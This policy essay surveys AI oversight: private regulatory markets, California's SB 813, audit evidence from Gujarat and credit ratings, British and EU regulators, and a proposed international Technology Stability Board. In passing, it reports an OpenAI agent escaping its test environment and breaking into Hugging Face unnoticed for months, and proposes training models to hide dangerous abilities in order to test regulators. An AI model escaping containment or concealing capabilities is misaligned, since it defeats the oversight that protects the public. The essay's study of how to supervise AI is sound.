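C loses its licence, and its clients have 60 days to sign with A or B. C's low price had probably won it a lot of business, which it has now lost. B did much better than the target, but its clients pay an extra $1 million and gain nothing from the better results. B will probably look for savings, even if its results get somewhat worse. Hadfield and Clark accept this because the government sets the public standard in their scheme. The government has also learned from B that a target three times as strict is achievable and roughly what it would cost.

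The sample has to be large. If inspectors examined only 20,000 tasks, the target would allow two unauthorised actions, and C would pass by luck nearly one time in five.

*Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of a market for private AI regulators, warns against governments paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Developers would learn how hard the regulators were looking and behave just well enough to avoid being caught, which would leave the regulators little reason to improve their methods. The paper recommends rewarding regulators by default and withholding the reward from any that miss something they should have caught.

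Hadfield and Clark also hope that private regulators would work across borders. A regulator licensed in both Canada and Japan could check a company once for both markets, while each country kept its own targets. And governments would have fewer organisations to watch, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. This would help with the many firms that build products on general-purpose models, but not with frontier developers, since there are only about five of them.

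### SB 813 and other attempts at legislation

California's SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, began in March 2025 as a proposal for the state attorney general to designate private bodies that would certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have been immune from civil lawsuits over harm its model caused, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill offered only a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove in court, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

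The immunity would have created demand for certificates without requiring anyone to buy one. It would also have given every developer a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and left victims to bear the losses when a developer chose a bad one.

A year later the bill had a different design. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a seven-member state commission that would have written both minimum and advanced safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, cybersecurity and all the other fields that AI affects.

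Both houses passed a milder bill, without the commission, on 30 August 2026, by 53 votes to 4 and 37 to 0, and Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations" and how they can lose that status. An auditor may take money from the company it assesses, but the amount cannot depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire an auditor. If a model harms somebody and the case goes to court, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

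California will license auditors without requiring anyone to buy an audit or setting the outcomes that Hadfield and Clark want. An auditor can lose its status for a conflict of interest or poor record-keeping, but the law does not mention its clients' safety records. Demand for audits will have to come from insurers, cautious customers and developers who want evidence to show a jury.

The state has struggled to go further. The Assembly committee found that several earlier bills, including SB 53, had required audits at some stage, but that none became law with the requirement intact. Business groups argued that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent". That objection was fair, but auditors are unlikely to appear in large numbers until audits are mandatory.

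Other states have also taken cautious first steps. Virginia ordered a study of independent verification in April 2026, and Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom (2026), an advocacy group that sponsored SB 813 and promotes the idea nationally. The FRONTIER Act in Congress comes closest to a regulatory market, since it would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier.

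### Does competition produce better methods or laxer ones?

Private regulators can compete for clients by testing more cleverly or by demanding less of them. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence to stop regulators from demanding less. An Indian experiment tested how such a market behaves in pollution regulation.

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports. An audit firm could not keep the same client for more than three years in a row. These rules had much in common with a regulatory market, but a factory could buy a report for $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the measurements.

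*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed the audit rules for half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The regulator randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. A separate technical team made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

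Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory meeting the pollution standard. Many were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut false passes by 80%, to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones. Factories responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the biggest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

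The experiment is strong evidence that a licence does not keep auditors honest when their clients can choose them and nobody repeats their measurements. It is harder to tell which change mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them all together. If it was the repeat visits, a regulatory market could include them and still let developers choose their regulators. But the scheme has a serious problem if random assignment mattered most, because assigning regulators at random removes the choice that makes the scheme a market.

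Credit ratings offer a more direct test of competition. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used Fitch's growth as a natural experiment. As Fitch's market share rose, the two older agencies issued higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and worse at predicting which borrowers would default. These changes suggest that competition made the ratings less informative.

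However, Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings were changing for other reasons. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), a re-examination by Bae, Kang and Wang, adjusted for such differences between industries and found no evidence that competition inflated ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government bonds from 2000 to 2016, found that grades from Moody's and Standard & Poor's rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after a smaller rival, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate grades.

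The evidence from credit ratings is therefore less unfavorable to regulatory markets than Becker and Milbourn's paper alone would suggest. But none of it shows competition improving rating methods, and such improvement is the main reason for having a regulatory market. Hadfield and Clark themselves cite the rating agencies as a warning. They blame the lack of government oversight and the agencies' legal protections from liability for their mistakes.

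They also concede that competition may fail if there are too few companies to regulate. Five developers and three regulators would mean one or two clients each. A regulator that annoyed a client could lose half or all of its income long before the government had enough evidence to revoke a rival's licence for being too soft. For frontier models it would probably be better to copy Gujarat by assigning regulators at random and paying them from a common fund. Regulators could still compete for the licence, and the government could give more work to those with the best record. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposals go part of the way by suggesting pooled or public money for evaluators.

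### Measuring disasters that have not happened

A government can revoke a private regulator's licence for bad results only if it can measure those results. It can count unauthorised payments or car crashes, but an AI model may never cause a pandemic, and the government would not want to wait for one before judging the regulator.

Suppose the government will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that any one model causes a catastrophe. A careless regulator oversees five models whose actual risk is ten times as high, at 1 in 100. The chance that nothing happens in ten years is:

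(1 − 1/100)^50 ≈ 61%

A regulator that met the target exactly would have about a 95% chance of going ten years without a disaster. After ten such years, the government would still have very little idea which of the two it had licensed. The models would also have changed many times by then.

A government can measure proxies for the catastrophe, such as how often testers get dangerous instructions out of a model or how many near misses occur. But it then has to decide which measures are good evidence about the real danger, and it set up the market for private regulators because it did not know how to do that. Hadfield and Clark would have the group of experts judge what counts as "high confidence" and revise their view as they learn more. That may be the best anyone can do, but it is closer to ordinary supervision than to rewarding measured results.

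Planting faults is a more promising way to test private regulators. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A government laboratory could train models to hide known dangerous abilities, then give them to each private regulator mixed in with harmless ones. If one regulator found 18 of 20 planted faults and another found 9, officials would have a reason to act without waiting for a disaster. The test would show only how well regulators find the kinds of fault the laboratory thought to plant.

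Regulatory markets therefore look better suited to frequent, countable harms than to the rare catastrophes that worry most people about frontier models.

### Supervision by contract

All these schemes need a law. *Who Can Say No?*, from October 2026, describes an arrangement that could start without one. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but point out that the evaluators would have no power to stop anything. They propose a contract that would give that power to a supervisor inside each laboratory.

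The supervisor could halt actions on a short, published list: starting a training run above a set amount of computation, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the company's board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The participating companies would pay into a common fund, so that none of them paid its own supervisor directly. The chief executive could not dismiss the person with the power to halt these actions.

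The third item on the list would have been relevant to the break-in at Hugging Face, though OpenAI did not let its agent out deliberately. A supervisor could have acted only after noticing the escape. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

Banking provides a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks belonged to a clearing house, which examined members when rumours spread and could suspend or expel them. Expulsion was damaging because a bank needed the clearing house to settle its payments. An AI developer that left the contract would lose nothing comparable unless others penalised it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business.

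They acknowledge the plan's limits. A contract binds only those who sign it, and it is weakest when stopping would mean losing years of work, because the company could withdraw, restructure or move the project abroad. A developer that signed alone would also fall behind its rivals, so the powers to stop training and release would take effect only after enough companies had joined. The supervisor would depend on the company for information and would often have worked in the industry. They have not yet worked out how to handle open models. They conclude that lasting oversight needs a statute, and for now they ask companies only to publish who holds these powers and how long each model took to build and to check. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

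The independent body is the least developed part of the plan. It would have five to seven members, with no contributor providing more than 20% of its funding. Under the draft terms, it is not a regulator and would not inspect model weights. Yet only this body could extend an emergency stop, so it might have to decide, without being able to examine the model, whether a training run was too dangerous to continue. Like a coordinated slowdown, an agreement among rivals to accept these stops would probably need an antitrust exemption.

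## Coordination among the regulators a country already has

Registers and licensed private regulators would take years to set up, but most countries already have authorities for medicine, finance and personal data. Britain decided against a central AI regulator and has relied on its existing authorities since 2023, when a government white paper asked them to apply five broad principles, including safety and fairness, to AI in their own fields.

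The case for that decision is that existing regulators already know the fields where harm occurs. A program that misreads a scan can hurt a patient, and medical regulators have long experience of deciding whether a device is good enough to use on patients. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices by 2025, without a general AI law. A central AI regulator would have to hire its own radiologists and lending specialists, or keep asking the existing authorities for advice.

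Existing authorities can also act as soon as a product appears. The rules on investment advice apply whether a person or a program gives it, so nobody has to define AI or choose a compute threshold first. Some of these authorities can impose harsher sanctions than most AI laws allow. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can withdraw a firm's permission to do business, while California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

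### What the existing authorities miss

This approach works less well when the fault lies in the model. If a bank's chatbot misleads customers, the FCA can question the bank, but the bank may have bought the chatbot from a software firm that rents its model from a developer in California. Each company knows only part of what could go wrong, and Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that some faults appear only when the system's components work together. They would leave the bank with the main responsibility but recognise that its suppliers share some of it. Microsoft funds their project but, as a seller of AI services, would not obviously benefit from this conclusion.

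Regulators may also miss a fault that affects several sectors. If a model tends to produce false figures, a medical regulator might see a few wrong doses and the FCA might see a few wrong interest rates, and neither would have a reason to connect the two.

British financial regulators have limited power over the companies that supply financial firms. Since 2025 they have been able to set rules for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, once the Treasury has designated them. But these rules are mainly about keeping services running, so a supplier whose model was always available but gave poor advice could still comply.

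Each authority also needs people who understand the models. Borgogno and Perrazzelli, of the Bank of Italy, give the example of a financial service that combines AI with personal data from household devices. Such a service could concern the authorities for finance, data protection, competition, telecommunications and intellectual property. If each of the five hired six specialists to test language models, 30 people would be running similar tests on the same few models. In 2024 the British government gave its regulators a total of £10 million for AI skills. At Thomas's estimate of $1 million a year for a very good engineer, that would pay for about 13 such engineers for one year.

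Authorities may also make conflicting demands of the same company. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, discusses the logs that users of high-risk systems must keep for at least six months so that officials can trace what went wrong. These logs may contain personal data, which companies must normally delete once they no longer need it. Data-protection law makes an exception for records that another law requires, so a company can usually satisfy both authorities if the requirement to keep the logs clearly applies.

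### Britain's voluntary forum

Four British regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Its founders in 2020 were the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which handles data protection, and Ofcom, which handles telecoms, broadcasting and online safety. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) became a full member in 2021, but the medicines regulator has not joined.

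Under the DRCF's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the four chief executives meet every quarter, agree a yearly plan and normally split the costs equally. Their decisions should be unanimous but do not bind members, and any member can leave after giving notice. If the FCA and the ICO disagree about a chatbot, they can discuss it at the forum, but the forum cannot settle it.

The DRCF's best-documented project was slow, although the DRCF maintains that its voluntary status lets members respond quickly. In April 2024 it began a year-long pilot that gave free, informal advice to businesses whose products fell under at least two of the four regulators. According to the DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025), 30 businesses applied, nine received full answers and 11 received some help. The target was to answer within 56 days, but the answers took between 93 and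 169 days, partly because every regulator involved had to approve each one and partly because some applicants needed help working out what to ask.

The businesses that received advice valued it, and one made Britain a priority market as a result. But if four regulators need up to five and a half months to agree on non-binding advice, they might need longer to agree on action against a company, though they would presumably move faster in an emergency.

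The forum has also helped its members reach a common view of new technology. In March 2026 it published a joint paper on AI agents. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* explains that one agent can come under data-protection, competition, financial and online-safety law at once. All four members think existing law applies to agents, according to Ashurst's *exploring risk and regulatory remits in the emerging landscape of agentic AI*. The joint paper does not set policy, so a company still has to ask each regulator what its rules require.

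### The AI Security Institute and the missing bill

None of the four regulators routinely tests frontier models before release. The AI Security Institute does, but it is not a regulator. The government set it up in 2023 inside what is now its technology department. It relies on developers for access to models. It can warn a company or a minister that a model is dangerous, but it cannot demand documents, delay a release or impose a fine.

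Ministers pay attention to the Institute. In late November 2026 it warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed how uncertain this was. Burnham read the passage to a committee of MPs the next day, and *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who published it, had asked whether the companies would accept Burnham's principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham answered that even people in the industry were worried and thought intervention was necessary.

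The Prime Minister has not so far proposed to compel companies. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he offered them the Institute's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It can settle disputes between ministers but not between the FCA and the ICO, because Parliament made both regulators independent so that politicians could not direct their cases.

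A new law could give the Institute powers. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. The government now wants an international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), and hopes to reach one during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Waiting could spare developers rules that apply only in Britain, but it makes the timing of a British law depend on other governments.

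### One complaint in Britain

In a hypothetical case, a woman in Leeds asks a general-purpose chatbot what to do with £40,000 she has inherited. It asks about her income, debts and health, then tells her to put all of it into one company's shares. She does, and loses half the money. She later learns that parts of her conversation appeared in another user's chat.

Recommending particular shares to someone is normally a regulated activity in Britain. If her bank had provided the chatbot, the FCA could demand the records and order changes, and she could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. But she used the developer's own app, and the developer is not a financial firm. The FCA would first have to establish that the chatbot's reply counted as regulated advice, while the developer would point to the disclaimer under the text box. The FCA might then have to go to court to get her money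 back, and the ombudsman generally cannot help with firms the FCA does not authorise.

The leak is a matter for the ICO, which can order the company to change how it handles data and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The CMA could act if the company had advertised the chatbot as a reliable financial guide. Ofcom would probably have no role, since bad advice is not in itself illegal content.

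The FCA and the ICO could share their findings, within limits. Officials at either can commit a crime by disclosing confidential information about a company without legal authority, though there are exceptions for helping other regulators. Neither is well placed to find out why the model gave this advice, or whether it is giving the same advice to thousands of other people. The AI Security Institute could investigate that, but it concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons.

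In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised pictures of real people. Ofcom opened an investigation into X that month, and the ICO began its own in February. But Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of such pictures in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots. The government promised to extend the law.

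### How the EU divides the work

In the EU, national market surveillance authorities police AI systems, much as they police toys and machinery. Countries organise this differently. Ireland named 15 authorities in 2025, including its central bank and its Data Protection Commission. The AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, advises the authorities and the Commission. It tries to keep their decisions consistent but cannot overrule them. If one country restricts an AI system and another objects, the Commission normally has six months to decide whether the restriction is justified.

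The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved part of this work to the AI Office, which already supervised general-purpose models. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the office alone enforces the AI Act for a system if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. A developer therefore cannot avoid the AI Office by putting its chatbot in a subsidiary. The office also takes over AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, which would include Grok on X. These changes took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

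The amended Article 75, *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems and Mutual Assistance*, leaves some AI systems under the supervision of national authorities. These include systems related to regulated products such as medical devices, systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, and some systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. National authorities also supervise most organisations that only use AI. If a hospital in Lyon uses ChatGPT to draft letters, a French authority supervises the hospital and the AI Office supervises OpenAI.

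If the woman with the £40,000 lived in Lyon, the AI Office would be responsible for both the chatbot and its model. That fills the main gap in the British system, but it might not help her much. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not investment advice, so for a chatbot like this the Act mostly requires the company to make clear that she is talking to a machine. The French financial markets authority would still have to handle the advice, and data-protection authorities would have to handle the leak.

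If a French bank built the chatbot on another company's model, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the chatbot. An authority that cannot get the information it needs about a model can ask the AI Office, which must supply within 30 days whatever information it considers relevant. But this procedure covers only high-risk systems, so it would not help with investment advice. The main rules for high-risk systems also do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

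National authorities can also ask the AI Office to act against a company it supervises. The office has up to four months to say whether it will, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

The adopted text also restricts how officials can use what they learn. Information that the AI Office collects under its new powers over AI systems "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". If the office came across evidence of the leak while checking the chatbot, the company could object to that evidence being used in a data-protection case. But the amended Article 77 lets authorities that protect fundamental rights request documents from market surveillance authorities, and data-protection authorities would presumably qualify. It is unclear how the two provisions fit together. According to a recital, officials need the company's agreement to use information gathered under the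 AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, or the reverse, even though the Commission enforces both against the largest platforms.

The transfer also produced an odd difference in fines. A company that misleads the AI Office about a model can be fined up to 3% of turnover, but one that misleads it about a chatbot faces a ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, the same as for misleading a national authority.

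### The record of shared enforcement in data protection

The woman's complaint about the leak would probably go from the French data-protection authority to Ireland's. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one lead authority, the one in the country where it has its main establishment. For Google, Meta and, since 2024, OpenAI, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The lead authority investigates and sends the others a draft decision, and they have four weeks to object. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which every national authority has a vote, settles the dispute.

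On the GDPR's first day, the Austrian campaign group noyb filed complaints that Facebook and Instagram forced users to accept personalised advertising. The Irish commission took about 40 months to circulate a draft decision on Facebook. The commission accepted Meta's main legal argument and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million, mostly for unclear explanations to users. Ten other authorities objected, and the Board rejected Meta's argument. In January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints, the Irish commission announced fines of €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram. The Board had also told the commission to investigate Meta further. The commission challenged that instruction in court and lost in January 2025.

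Most of the delay came before the other authorities had a draft to object to, and their objections made the result much tougher, so this case is a weaker argument against sharing enforcement than it looks. In another case, the Irish commission proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of personal data to the United States, but fined the company €1.2 billion after the Board intervened. A single European authority with the Irish commission's views might have been quicker but would also have been more lenient.

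Authorities can sometimes act faster when none of them has the lead. In March 2023 OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so any national data protection authority could act against it. The Italian authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks while OpenAI added age checks and clearer privacy information. The order covered only one of the EU's 27 countries, though, and the other authorities set up a task force to share information.

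The EU has since reformed the procedure. A regulation adopted in November 2025 gives lead authorities 15 months for most cross-border investigations and up to 12 more for complex ones. It applies from April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR took effect.

### Central authority, hub or forum

A country that wants its authorities to work together on AI can put one authority in charge, build a hub of experts that serves the existing regulators, or rely on a voluntary forum.

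| | Shared staff | Information-sharing law | Who breaks a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central authority | Model experts and sector experts in one body | Rules for exchanging evidence with police, courts and foreign regulators | The head of the authority |
| Hub with sector regulators | One team of model testers, plus a few people in each regulator who can use their results | A duty to share in both directions, with protection for trade secrets | The hub on questions about the model, the sector regulator on its use |
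| Voluntary forum | Staff on loan for joint projects | Exceptions to each member's secrecy rules | Nobody |

A voluntary forum is cheap and needs no new law. It suits research and general guidance, where a delay of a few months does little harm. It handles urgent cases poorly because the most reluctant member can hold up a joint decision.

A central authority would settle disputes fastest, but it would have to rebuild knowledge that medical and financial regulators already have. It would probably also create new disputes over jurisdiction. If it handled every use of AI, it would soon be responsible for much of medicine and banking. Otherwise, someone would have to decide which uses it handled.

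A hub seems the best fit for general-purpose models, because the same few models are used in every sector. The FCA could ask the hub why a model recommends a particular share, and the hub could check whether other regulators had seen anything similar. In UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, recommends that supervisors keep "evidence libraries" of past failures and how they were corrected. If regulators shared a library, officials would have a chance of noticing that wrong doses in one sector and wrong interest rates in another were connected.

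The AI Office is already partly a hub, but its duty to answer national authorities' questions about models covers too few AI systems. Extending the 30-day procedure to every AI system would be a modest change, although the office would need more staff. Britain, by contrast, has a well-regarded team of testers and a forum where regulators meet, but no law requires the testers to help the regulators or developers to help the testers. Britain could also borrow from the GDPR by naming a lead regulator for each case, provided it set deadlines from the start.

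The main argument against giving the AI Security Institute legal powers is that developers might become less open with it. Engineers can now discuss a model's weaknesses with the Institute without worrying about a fine. Parliament could reduce this problem by leaving the testing to the Institute and giving an existing regulator the power to stop a release. Developers would still know that the Institute's findings could be used against them, so Parliament would also have to make access compulsory.

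## An international board to monitor systemic risk

A frontier developer may sell the same model in a hundred or more countries, but each country's authorities mostly see what happens within their own borders. Financial regulators had a similar problem before 2008. American International Group (AIG), a US insurer, had promised to cover losses on mortgage securities for banks in several countries, and it ran much of this business from London. No supervisor had a full picture of what AIG would owe if American house prices fell. In September 2008 the US government had to rescue the company, and a large part of the money was passed on to banks in France, Germany and Britain.

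Governments responded by creating the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which does macroprudential monitoring across borders. Canada now wants a similar board for AI.

### The Financial Stability Board

The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, founded the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in April 2009, less than seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. It replaced a smaller forum that the G7 countries had set up in 1999, in which China, India and Brazil had no seats. Finance ministries, central banks and market regulators from 24 countries and territories and the EU now sit on the FSB, alongside bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. The members make decisions by consensus, and their officials do most of the work because the FSB's secretariat in Basel has only a few dozen staff.

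One of the FSB's committees looks for vulnerabilities. If a central bank notices that domestic hedge funds are borrowing heavily, the committee can check whether the same funds are borrowing in London and Tokyo too. Twice a year, the FSB and the IMF privately brief finance ministers about unlikely events that would do great damage.

The FSB also sets standards, often with specialist bodies. Each year it lists the world's most systemically important banks, and the 2025 list had 29. A bank's score is roughly its average share of the total for all large banks in five categories: size, links to other institutions, business abroad, complexity, and how hard the bank would be to replace. A bank with an average share of 1.3% or more goes on the list and has to hold extra capital.

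The FSB relies on peer review to check whether members follow the standards. Officials from other countries examine one member, or one subject across all members, then discuss a draft report with the authorities concerned and publish their findings.

None of this is binding, because the FSB's charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Governments did not want foreign officials deciding how they should spend taxpayers' money on a failing bank. An informal body also needed no treaty, which is largely why it could start so quickly. But every standard has to be written into national law before it is binding. In 2015 the FSB recommended that by 2022 the largest banks should have capital and long-term debt worth at least 18% of their risk-adjusted assets, to absorb losses if they failed. The Federal Reserve adopted a rule in 2016, and the EU followed in 2019. About the harshest thing the FSB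 has done to a country is publish its name, as it did in 2011 with Libya and Venezuela, which had refused to discuss their compliance with financial standards.

### What the FSB has achieved

The FSB's clearest success is a worldwide system of company identifiers. When Lehman failed, its creditors struggled to work out which of its many subsidiaries owed them money. The FSB set up the organisation that runs the system, as WatersTechnology's *Carney Reappointed FSB Chairman* mentions, and more than two million companies and funds now have an identifier. Anyone pooling reports from several countries needs something like this to tell whether two reports concern the same firm.

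Large banks are also much better prepared for losses than they were in 2008. *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, a speech published by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), credits stronger supervision, better deposit insurance and new procedures for closing failed banks. That seems right, but much of this improvement came from national parliaments and the committee that sets bank capital rules, and nobody can say how much of it would have happened without the FSB.

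The main test came in March 2023, when Credit Suisse, one of the banks on the FSB's list, was close to failing. It had a plan for an orderly closure and plenty of debt to absorb losses. The Swiss government had a weekend to decide and evidently did not want to risk using the plan, so the authorities arranged a takeover by UBS, with public guarantees. The FSB later concluded that the plan could have worked.

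The FSB has been less successful outside banking. In March 2020 investors pulled their cash out of money market funds, which hold short-term debt, and central banks had to step in, although several countries had already reformed these funds after 2008. The FSB proposed further reforms in 2021, but several members had still not carried them out by 2024, when its own review found uneven progress.

In October 2025 the FSB warned that there might be herd behaviour if too many financial institutions relied on the same AI models and specialised hardware (Insurance Journal, *Global Financial Watchdogs to Ramp Up Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The following June it published sound practices for financial firms that use AI, though FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026) notes that these were not designed for the risks of frontier models. In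 August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20 about those risks, above all cyberattacks. He asked authorities to support the safe release of models (Financial Stability Board, 2026) and warned that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, 2026).

A financial body can't do much more than this. Bailey can ask banks to prepare for attacks, but the FSB has no members who supervise AI developers and no responsibility for hospitals or power grids.

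### From "technoprudentialism" to Canada's proposal

The idea of a counterpart for technology dates from at least August 2023, when the political consultancy Eurasia Group proposed one. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) coined its title word to mean finding and reducing the risks that new technologies pose to global stability before they cause harm, without stifling innovation. A companion paper, Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board. With support from national regulators and standards bodies, the board would assess vulnerabilities across the whole system and coordinate the response to a crisis. It would work closely with large technology companies, on the argument that they now matter to political stability as the biggest banks matter to finance. Ian Bremmer, who runs Eurasia Group, made the same case that month in *Foreign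 Affairs* with Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection.

The board was one of three institutions in the plan. Another was a scientific panel modelled on the one for climate change, and the UN created a 40-member panel on AI in 2025. The third was an arrangement between the United States and China, similar to arms control, to monitor advanced chips and data centres, but the two countries have not set one up.

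Eurasia Group hoped that technoprudential bodies would sit "above" geopolitics, as it thought financial bodies largely do. This was optimistic even in 2023. Financial officials cooperate because they have all seen a banking crisis spread between countries, but most governments had not yet seen AI cause anything comparable.

By September 2026 they had at least seen AI agents break into other organisations' computers. That month Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, who chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018, said that a global "technology stability" body like the FSB would make sense. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with G20 countries on 18 September and with the G7 four days later, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Solomon had probably come across the 2023 version, because before entering politics he was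 publisher of GZERO Media, which Eurasia Group owns.

Solomon said the Technology Stability Board would evaluate models before their release. This departs further from the FSB than the name suggests, because the FSB never examines banks. A board that tested models would need engineers, secure computers and access to unreleased products, and developers would want to know what would happen if a model failed the tests. Carney's later remarks were closer to the FSB's approach. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 November, he suggested that countries start by developing ways to monitor AI and sharing lessons from incidents, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

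Neither man appears to have announced who would sit on the board, who would pay for it or when it would open. The closest thing to a timetable so far is Solomon's statement on 3 December that countries needed to set something up "very quickly" (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). It is also unclear whether Canada wants to lead the effort. When reporters asked Solomon in September whether it was leading, he talked about domestic legislation and the $150 million Canada is putting into Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (paNOW, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*).

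Many governments support something of this kind. On 22 September, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, asked UN members to explore an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when models crossed "capability thresholds", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The other countries do not necessarily support the institution Canada has proposed. On the same day, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

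Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold governments to it (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). In early December 2026, Canada was talking to the right countries about its board, but no other government had publicly committed to joining.

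### What a technology board would watch

The obvious first task for the board is to track incidents. In November 2026 the European Commission was still asking OpenAI how many incidents it had recorded, while California was suing the company over at least 80. California's allegation may turn out to be wrong, but both authorities were seeking the same facts, and California seems to have been well ahead. If both had belonged to a board with a confidential register of incidents, the Commission could have started with California's list.

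A register needs a common definition of an incident, which does not yet exist. An unauthorised intrusion that causes no deaths may count as a serious incident under the EU's code but not as an incident at all under California's SB 53. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting format for AI incidents with 29 criteria, which a board could build on. The board would probably want reports of near misses as well, which Guterres also asked countries to be open about. Near misses are far more common than disasters, and a company loses less by admitting to one.

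A board could also pool reports to map how much the world depends on a few models, which no national regulator could do alone.

Imagine that banks in five countries screen payments for fraud with the same model, A. Each country's regulator sensibly requires a backup, and the banks all choose model B, from another developer. Each regulator then asks B's developer whether it could take over if A failed. The banks in each country would need 10% of B's computing capacity, and B has 30% to spare, so the developer says yes to all five. Every one of those answers is true. But if A fails, it fails everywhere:

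capacity needed = 5 countries × 10% = 50%

capacity available = 30%

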